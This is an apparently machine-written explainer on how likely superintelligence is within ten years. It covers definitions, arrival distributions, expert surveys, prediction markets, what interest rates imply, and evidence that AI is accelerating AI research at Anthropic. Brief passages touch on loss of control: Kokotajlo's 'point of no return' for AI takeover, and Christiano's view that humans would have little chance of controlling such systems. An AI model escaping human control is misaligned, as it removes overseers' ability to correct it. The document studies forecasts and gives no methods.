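# The probability of superintelligence within ten years, and how to test the forecast

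## What does a forecast of superintelligence within ten years claim?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, from scientific research to business strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but people have been trying for much longer to predict when machines would reach the weaker goal of human-level intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a 1972 poll of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. Today's forecasts come from company leaders, academic surveys, prediction markets and a few small groups dedicated to forecasting, and many of the predicted dates fall within the next ten years.

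In one well-known example, *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of 2023.

That sentence doesn't make clear what someone grading it in May 2033 should look for. The post introduces superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI), but the sentence with the date describes something milder. AI could beat experts in most domains without far outclassing everyone in nearly all of them. The post also doesn't name a judge or a test, or explain how to compare the output of a fleet of AI systems with that of a corporation. The deadline can be worked out from the post's date, but someone who repeats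 "within ten years" in 2026 moves it to 2036, and the forecast can't be tested if each retelling moves the deadline.

The bigger problem is the word "conceivable", which fits a probability of 2% about as well as one of 60%, so neither the arrival of superintelligence by 2033 nor its absence would prove the forecast wrong. But the forecast was part of an argument for international oversight, and a real possibility is enough for that argument. A forecast that anyone can grade has to specify what gets built, who decides whether it exists, the deadline, and the probability.

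### What would have to exist

Bostrom's definition covers any mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" rules out AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain. "Greatly" rules out a system that is only slightly better than human experts, but the definition doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

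Two groups have tried to specify how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional on nearly every cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, compares the AI with organizations instead. Its superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only 2010 technology, so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence first. An AI could plausibly meet the AI Futures Project's definition and still be outperformed by an entire research field.

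AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and definitions of it vary. Genewein and colleagues define it as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and tests ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception; GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research institute RAND, lists eight definitions from the literature and mostly uses the one that defines AGI as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level.

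Surveys usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the meaning of that term has changed too. When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013, it meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They defined it as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is much harder to achieve.

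The AI Futures Project forecasts two newer milestones. Its latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), describes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group adopted this milestone from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, according to Sarma and colleagues.

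The general milestones, from easiest to hardest, are AGI, TED-AI and superintelligence. SAR and HLMI are harder to place. SAR is below TED-AI because AI research is only one kind of expert work, but it could come before or after AGI. A system might be superb at AI research and still be worse than the median human at long-term memory or at reading a cluttered image. HLMI in the older sense is close to AGI. In the newer sense, read literally, it includes physical work such as wiring a new house for less than an electrician charges, which a superintelligence without good robots could not do.

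Some writers also use "superintelligence" for less capable systems. In November 2026 the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, by which he meant a system at the level of SAR or TED-AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that an SAR would soon build the more capable systems. That may be right, but in the AI Futures Project's simulations the step from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more computing power arrives, so a forecast date for SAR should not be read as one for superintelligence.

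Small changes of wording can move a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although the two sound like nearly the same event, the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggested, among other things, that thinking through particular occupations may have changed people's expectations, or that some respondents may have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

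### A capability, its effects and the point of no return

These milestones all describe what a machine can do, whereas transformative AI, another common forecasting target, is defined by its effect on the world. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, defined it more measurably as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable. Transformative AI does not correspond to a fixed level of capability, because an AI below superintelligence might transform the economy, and a superintelligence might not, at least for a while, if its developer kept it confined.

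Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then enters widely used products, and then measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. The delays between stages can be long. US factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so past delays may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

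Another date, the point of no return, matters more to people worried about losing control of AI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines it as the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He argues that it might come years before the usual milestones, such as a doubling of world output within four years. The date is important for planning but nearly useless for grading a forecast, because people might not notice it at the time.

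A forecast of superintelligence within ten years, on Bostrom's definition, claims that such a system will exist by then, which is the first of RAND's stages. An ordinary-looking economy at the end of 2036 would be some evidence against the forecast, since a system that capable should have visible effects, but it would not prove the forecast wrong.

### Reading a distribution of dates

Careful forecasters express a belief about when something will happen as an arrival distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible date. A single year is a poor substitute. The table shows a made-up distribution starting in December 2026.

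| By the end of | Probability that superintelligence has arrived | Increase since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3 points |
| 2028 | 9% | 6 points |
| 2029 | 17% | 8 points |
| 2030 | 24% | 7 points |
| 2031 | 30% | 6 points |
| 2032 | 35% | 5 points |
| 2033 | 39% | 4 points |
| 2034 | 42% | 3 points |
| 2035 | 44% | 2 points |
| 2036 | 46% | 2 points |
| 2041 | 54% | 8 points over five years |

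The ten-year probability is 46%, the entry for 2036. The median, the date at which the probability reaches 50%, is around the middle of 2039. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2029, when the probability increases most. So an accurate headline about this forecaster could read "superintelligence most likely in 2029", "even odds by 2039", or "probably not within ten years".

The hazard rate is the chance that superintelligence arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. It equals the increase in the cumulative probability during that year divided by the probability that superintelligence had not arrived by the start of the year. The forecaster gives a 91% chance that it will not have arrived by the start of 2029 and adds 8 percentage points during that year, so the hazard rate is 8/91, or about 9%. For 2036 it is 2/56, a little under 4%. This forecaster thinks that if the current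 burst of progress does not produce superintelligence, it will probably take a long time to arrive.

Another forecaster might give superintelligence a 6% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived already. The chance of ten years passing without it is then 0.94 to the tenth power, or 54%, which leaves the same 46% for arrival by the end of 2036. Although the two forecasters agree about the decade, they would disagree about 2037 if 2036 ended without superintelligence. The second would still give that year 6%, and the first would give it about 3%.

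Forecasters rarely fill in such a table year by year. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve through them, and averaged the curves. The answers depended on whether the question fixed the probability or the year. Respondents asked to name the year for a fixed probability gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked to name the probability for a fixed year.

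The distributions also tend to have long tails on the late side, because superintelligence cannot arrive before today but could take a century. In late 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for wide distributions in general, on the grounds that well-informed people have disagreed about the dates for years and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that the others have worse judgment.

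A long tail of later dates pulls a forecast's median past its most likely year, and readers can confuse the two. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman in 2027. Many readers took the title as the predicted date. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median had moved later by publication.

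*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the actual medians. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the group defines as TED-AI, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a slower forecast that winter, *The Guardian* and several other newspapers compared the most likely year from the old forecast with the median from the new one, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and it has since moved earlier again.

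### Forecasts with conditions attached

Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast therefore covers only the case in which governments and companies do not choose to hold AI back.

Turning a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one requires the chance of a slowdown and the chance that superintelligence arrives anyway if one happens. For example, a forecaster might give superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving within ten years without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall probability is then 0.75 × 70% plus 0.25 × 20%, or 57.5%. This forecaster may agree with someone whose unconditional forecast is 57.5%, even though the 70% makes it look as if they disagree.

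This condition may not hold. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause in frontier AI development in the same post. If they get one, their forecast no longer applies, and the lack of an SAR by the end of 2027 would be very little evidence of how good it was. Conditions also differ between forecasts. In an earlier 2026 update, the AI Futures Project assumed progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which, read literally, excludes ordinary commercial delays as well as deliberate ones. Respondents to both HLMI surveys had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which rules out wars and disasters and perhaps, depending on the reader, a pause.

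Müller and Bostrom used a different sort of condition when they asked about superintelligence itself. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and asked how likely it was that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Converting these answers to calendar dates requires a separate forecast for HLMI. Someone who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, the survey's median, and superintelligence a 75% chance within thirty years of HLMI would be committed to at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070.

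## What probabilities do forecasters give?

As of late 2026, a few prominent AI researchers think superintelligence has a large chance of arriving within one to three years, while larger panels of experts don't expect even human-level AI until around the middle of the century. Hardly anyone in either group has published a probability for superintelligence by the end of 2036, so comparing their forecasts takes some arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

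### Forecasts for the next few years

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Their methods gave dates for SAR ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date is the median of the runs of their simulation that match a recent estimate of how much AI is already accelerating AI research. The latest comes from extrapolating workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up.

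The AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate influenced Lifland and colleagues' forecast more than any other piece of evidence. They published in a hurry and warned that their modeling might contain errors, although they doubted that any error would change the main conclusions.

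TED-AI is a step below superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues cite a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if it can keep improving itself through better software alone.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe" one in three if AI developers do not slow down. He gave the estimate in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which is close to Bostrom's definition, and said humans would have little chance of controlling them. Patel's summary describes them as powerful enough to overthrow the government.

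Three days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Christiano's estimate of one in three justifies "may", but it also means he thinks superintelligence probably won't arrive within the year, even at full speed.

Later that month Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly about the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms used to make better AI, without needing more hardware. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that within three years such a loop would run long enough to produce about ten years of progress in six months, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

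In Patel's introduction, the 20% and the 50% are instead the chances that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. AI might also get that good through ordinary progress, so neither figure is the full probability that it will by then. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so he gives it less than even odds of happening by the end of 2036. Patel has argued that extreme superintelligence could come soon.

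Patel reports that the two men did not consider the gap between their probabilities huge. One probability is equivalent to odds of one to four, and the other to odds of at least one to one.

### Surveys and panels

The largest survey of AI researchers gives much later dates. Grace and colleagues combined the answers they collected in autumn 2023 and estimated a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. AI Impacts, the research group that runs these surveys, lists another round in 2024 in its *FAQ*, so the 2023 figures are no longer the most recent.

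The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures, collected in April and May 2026 by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists.

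The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Experts then gave dates on the assumption that it would happen, with a median of 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057, though multiplying medians like this is only approximate. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

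LEAP also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale whose top level is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave the top level an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A world with superintelligence in wide use would presumably belong at that level, but superintelligence could also exist by 2040 without having changed the world very much yet.

An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute about what its answers meant. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute reported this expected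 share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 30%, and so would one who thinks that result is only slightly more likely than not.

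One of the institute's researchers defended the question as a way to reward accurate answers when no objective test exists. A respondent's predicted vote share can equal the probability they assign. If the panel is sure to vote unanimously in 2030, a respondent who gives "rapid" a 23% chance should expect it to get 23% of the vote on average. But respondents might instead report the most likely result, which would be 0%, and a real panel would probably split. By early December 2025, the institute had reworded its report to describe the answers as predicted votes.

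Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record, asked eight members about AGI on 21 January 2023. They defined AGI as a system that can pass for human under determined questioning, competing against a human who is in the top 5% for general knowledge and can consult experts. On average, they gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and 63% by 2050. When they instead named the years by which AGI would have a given chance of arriving, the averages were 2026 for a 10% chance and 2041 for 50%. Individual answers for 50% ranged from 2034 to 2060. The group's record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, so it is weak evidence of their accuracy on forecasts this long.

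Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that the expected wait for AGI on the site had fallen from about fifty years to about five, measured from 2025, even for a version of the question that requires robotics. They put the central estimates of prediction markets more generally in the 2030s.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
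| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence, if developers do not slow down | About 33% within a year |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI beyond any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | The same event | Around 20% before 2029 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by vote of the panel | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
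| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AGI | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |

### What interest rates are said to imply

Financial markets may also provide a forecast. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People have less reason to save if they expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract their money. Real rates were not high, so the three concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

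The argument rests on a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including any yearly risk of death), g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 20%, the real rate rises to 21%.

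But investors who think a boom is merely possible would move rates much less. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 20% in five years. If investors were certain of this, the ten-year real rate would be 12%, the average of five years at 3% and five at 21%. If they gave it a one-in-three chance, the rate would be 5.2%. At a 10% chance, it would be 3.6%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market. The rise is less than proportional because a bond's price is an average over the possible outcomes, and the bond keeps its full value in those without a boom. Normal-looking rates are therefore decent evidence that investors are not close to certain of a boom, but weak evidence that they put its chance below 10%.

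The main objection is that prices reflect only what investors believe, and most of them may never have thought seriously about superintelligence. The few who have could bet on higher rates and move prices toward their forecast, but they might have to hold the bet for years. If other investors don't agree with them before superintelligence arrives, the winnings will come when money may matter little to them. Rates also depend on other things, such as government deficits and heavy borrowing by AI companies to build data centers. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which pushes rates down.

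### Why the forecasts differ so much

The forecasts differ partly because the events in the table range from human-level AI to superintelligence. The harder events should come later, but the people forecasting the hardest ones mostly give the earliest dates, so the differences in definition hide some of the disagreement. If Christiano and the median LEAP expert had answered the same question, their forecasts would differ even more. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

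Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded, and the gap between HLMI and full automation of labor appears even in ten-year forecasts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) examined the raw answers from the 2023 researcher survey. Some respondents had given the probability of HLMI by 2033, and others the probability of full automation by then.

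| Probability within ten years | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 10% | 18% |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 0% | 6% |

So a journalist could truthfully report that AI researchers gave human-level AI a 0%, 6%, 10% or 18% chance within ten years. The means are higher because a minority gave large probabilities. About 15% of respondents gave HLMI a chance of 50% or more, and at least as many gave it zero. Adamczewski combined the two versions, took medians, and got a 20% chance by 2048, with the middle half of researchers ranging from 1% to 60%. Using only the HLMI version and averaging as Grace and colleagues did gives a 20% chance by 2031. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results have had far more coverage than the later dates for full automation.

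Researchers also predicted HLMI sooner when they named a year instead of a probability. The median researcher who named a year put a 10% chance of HLMI five years away, while the median probability given for HLMI within ten years was also 10%.

Even the format of the answer can affect the forecast. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in" some number, and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Most people don't have a precise probability in mind for events like these, and seem to construct one from cues in the question.

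Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of HLMI. The median was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and 50% among the most-cited AI authors. The conference attendees were also more than twice as likely to reply (65% against 29%). People who find the subject exciting or alarming are more likely to work on it, attend events about it and answer surveys. Samotsvety acknowledged that this might have affected which of its members took part.

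A forecaster's profession seems to matter less. In the first three LEAP surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 (8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% expected by chance. The heads of AI companies are the exception. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was about 100% likely to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and in August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in perhaps five to ten years. Company heads have commercial reasons to sound confident, but they also see unreleased systems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that their forecasts over the previous eighteen months had been only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters had predicted much slower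 progress than occurred.

Several of the forecasters also know one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Samotsvety thanked Lifland, among others, for contributing to its 2023 exercise, and Lifland and Kokotajlo write their forecasts together.

The 2023 researcher survey and the Samotsvety forecast also predate almost all of the recent progress, and Samotsvety's came out before GPT-4. Opinions on this subject can change quickly. The researchers' median for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Samotsvety's members gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 in their previous forecast, and a 50% chance by 2041 in January 2023. They attributed the change partly to having had more time to think and partly to using the newest systems. The same people would probably give earlier dates today, but how much earlier is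 a guess.

### Converting a forecast to the ten-year question

Samotsvety published every member's answers, so its numbers are a good example of how to turn a forecast of AGI into one of superintelligence by the end of 2036.

The simplest method is to draw a straight line between the average dates, 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2041. The probability of AGI then rises 40 percentage points over fifteen years, or about 2.7 points a year, and reaches about 37% by 2036.

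Other reasonable choices give higher figures. The same line passes through only 21% in 2030, but the forecasters said 31% when asked about that year directly. Starting the line from that answer gives 41% by 2036. The average date of 2041 is also late largely because two members chose 2050 and 2060. The median member chose 2038, and a line to that date gives 43% by 2036.

All of these figures include the 10% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026. If 2026 ends without it, the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up so that they still add to 100%. The 37% then becomes 26.7 divided by 90, or about 30%. This adjustment accounts for AGI not having arrived, but not for anything else people have learned since January 2023, including how much better AI has become.

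If superintelligence always arrives five years after AGI, it arrives by the end of 2036 only if AGI arrives by the end of 2031. That delay halves the probability to 15%.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected a longer and less certain delay between AGI and superintelligence. Their median answers were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of AGI and a 75% chance within thirty, and a straight line between the two gives the chance for any delay in between. If AGI arrived at the end of 2028, eight years before the deadline, the chance of superintelligence in time would be 24%. If it arrived at the end of 2034, with two years left, the chance would be 10%. The average over all possible arrival dates from 2027 to 2036 is about 16%. Multiplying this by the 30% chance that AGI arrives in that period gives roughly a 5% chance of superintelligence by the deadline.

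| Delay from AGI to superintelligence | Chance of superintelligence by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One year | 27% |
| Five years | 15% |
| Müller and Bostrom's median answers | 5% |

The same forecast of AGI therefore gives 5% to 30%, depending on the delay. The last row changes only a little with the answers of Müller and Bostrom's separate groups, which give about 3% for the most-cited authors and 7% for the AGI conference attendees. Assuming a constant yearly chance between the two points, instead of a straight line, raises the 5% to 6%.

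There are good reasons to think that 5% is too low. Some forecasters now expect a delay of months, mainly because of AI systems doing AI research, and respondents in 2012 and 2013 had not seen AI do any significant share of that work. They were also asked about a starting point further from superintelligence, since HLMI in that poll only had to match a typical human in most professions, while Samotsvety's AGI has to match an unusually knowledgeable person who can consult experts. However, a one-year delay assumes that the feedback loop works, and Erdil gives a large feedback loop only a 10–20% chance in the next three years.

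Christiano's forecast covers one year, so it has to be converted to ten. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, its chance within ten years must be at least that high. How much higher depends on the chance he would give each later year if it hadn't yet arrived. If he gave each of the remaining nine years a 3% chance, the ten-year probability would be 49%. At 10% a year, it would be 74%. Both figures still assume that nobody slows down.

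## Why might it arrive within ten years?

The main argument for superintelligence within ten years is that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. This would speed up the research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress would keep accelerating. The improvements would then carry over from AI research to nearly every other kind of thinking.

Each step depends on the earlier ones. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the steps before it held, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%. By late 2026 there was direct evidence for the first two steps, much of it from one company, Anthropic. The third step depends on a quantity that researchers can estimate only roughly, and the case for the fourth is based mostly on how earlier breakthroughs spread. Superintelligence could also arrive more slowly, through ten more years of ordinary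 progress.

### How much AI research AI already does

Coding was the first part of AI research that AI took over. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures according to which AI wrote a few percent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produce eight times as many lines of code per day as they used to, but calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because more code does not necessarily mean more research.

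The whole tasks AI can complete are a better guide to its progress than the lines of code it writes. In March 2026, AI did just 1% of Anthropic's research work with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August that share had reached 26%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes a test in which each new Claude model must speed up a piece of training code. The best model in May 2025 made the code run about three times as fast, and an unreleased model in April 2026 made it run 52 times as fast.

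METR measures the trend from outside the companies. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It finds that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

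If the current trend continues, the horizon will reach a working month in about ten months and a working year in a little under two years. An analysis of METR's previous update, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that the fast pace would end in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was that much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and that companies could not keep raising its share of their computing power for long. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

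A model with a long time horizon may still be unable to do a researcher's job. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons on real work inside OpenAI are about 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay each milestone by only five doublings, or a year and a half, but Naam finds that it is widening.

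### How much faster the research is going

The best evidence that research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, so the team could see progress that outsiders can't.

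METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

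The 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

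Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says it saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to trust its judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

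For overall progress to double in speed, researchers must work more than twice as fast, because they control only part of what drives progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster they must be. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total growth rate. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to contribute two and a half times as much.

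Better algorithms require experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and researchers do not run experiments any faster, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to around ten times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

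This estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same arithmetic gives about three times as much labor, before any allowance for harder ideas. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that each line was as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

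OpenAI reported that the top tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August (cited in Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). These figures show heavier use of AI, but they don't measure how much faster the company's research is going.

### When AI could take over the research entirely

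Lifland and colleagues used six methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace a company's human researchers, might arrive. Each method extends a different trend or model.

| Method | Main assumption | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgment about what to try next keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up are right, and keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
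| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation along the recent curve | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point of capability speeds up research by a larger factor than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI can keep accelerating through better software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered simulation | The group's simulation has the right structure, and only its settings were wrong | February 2027 |

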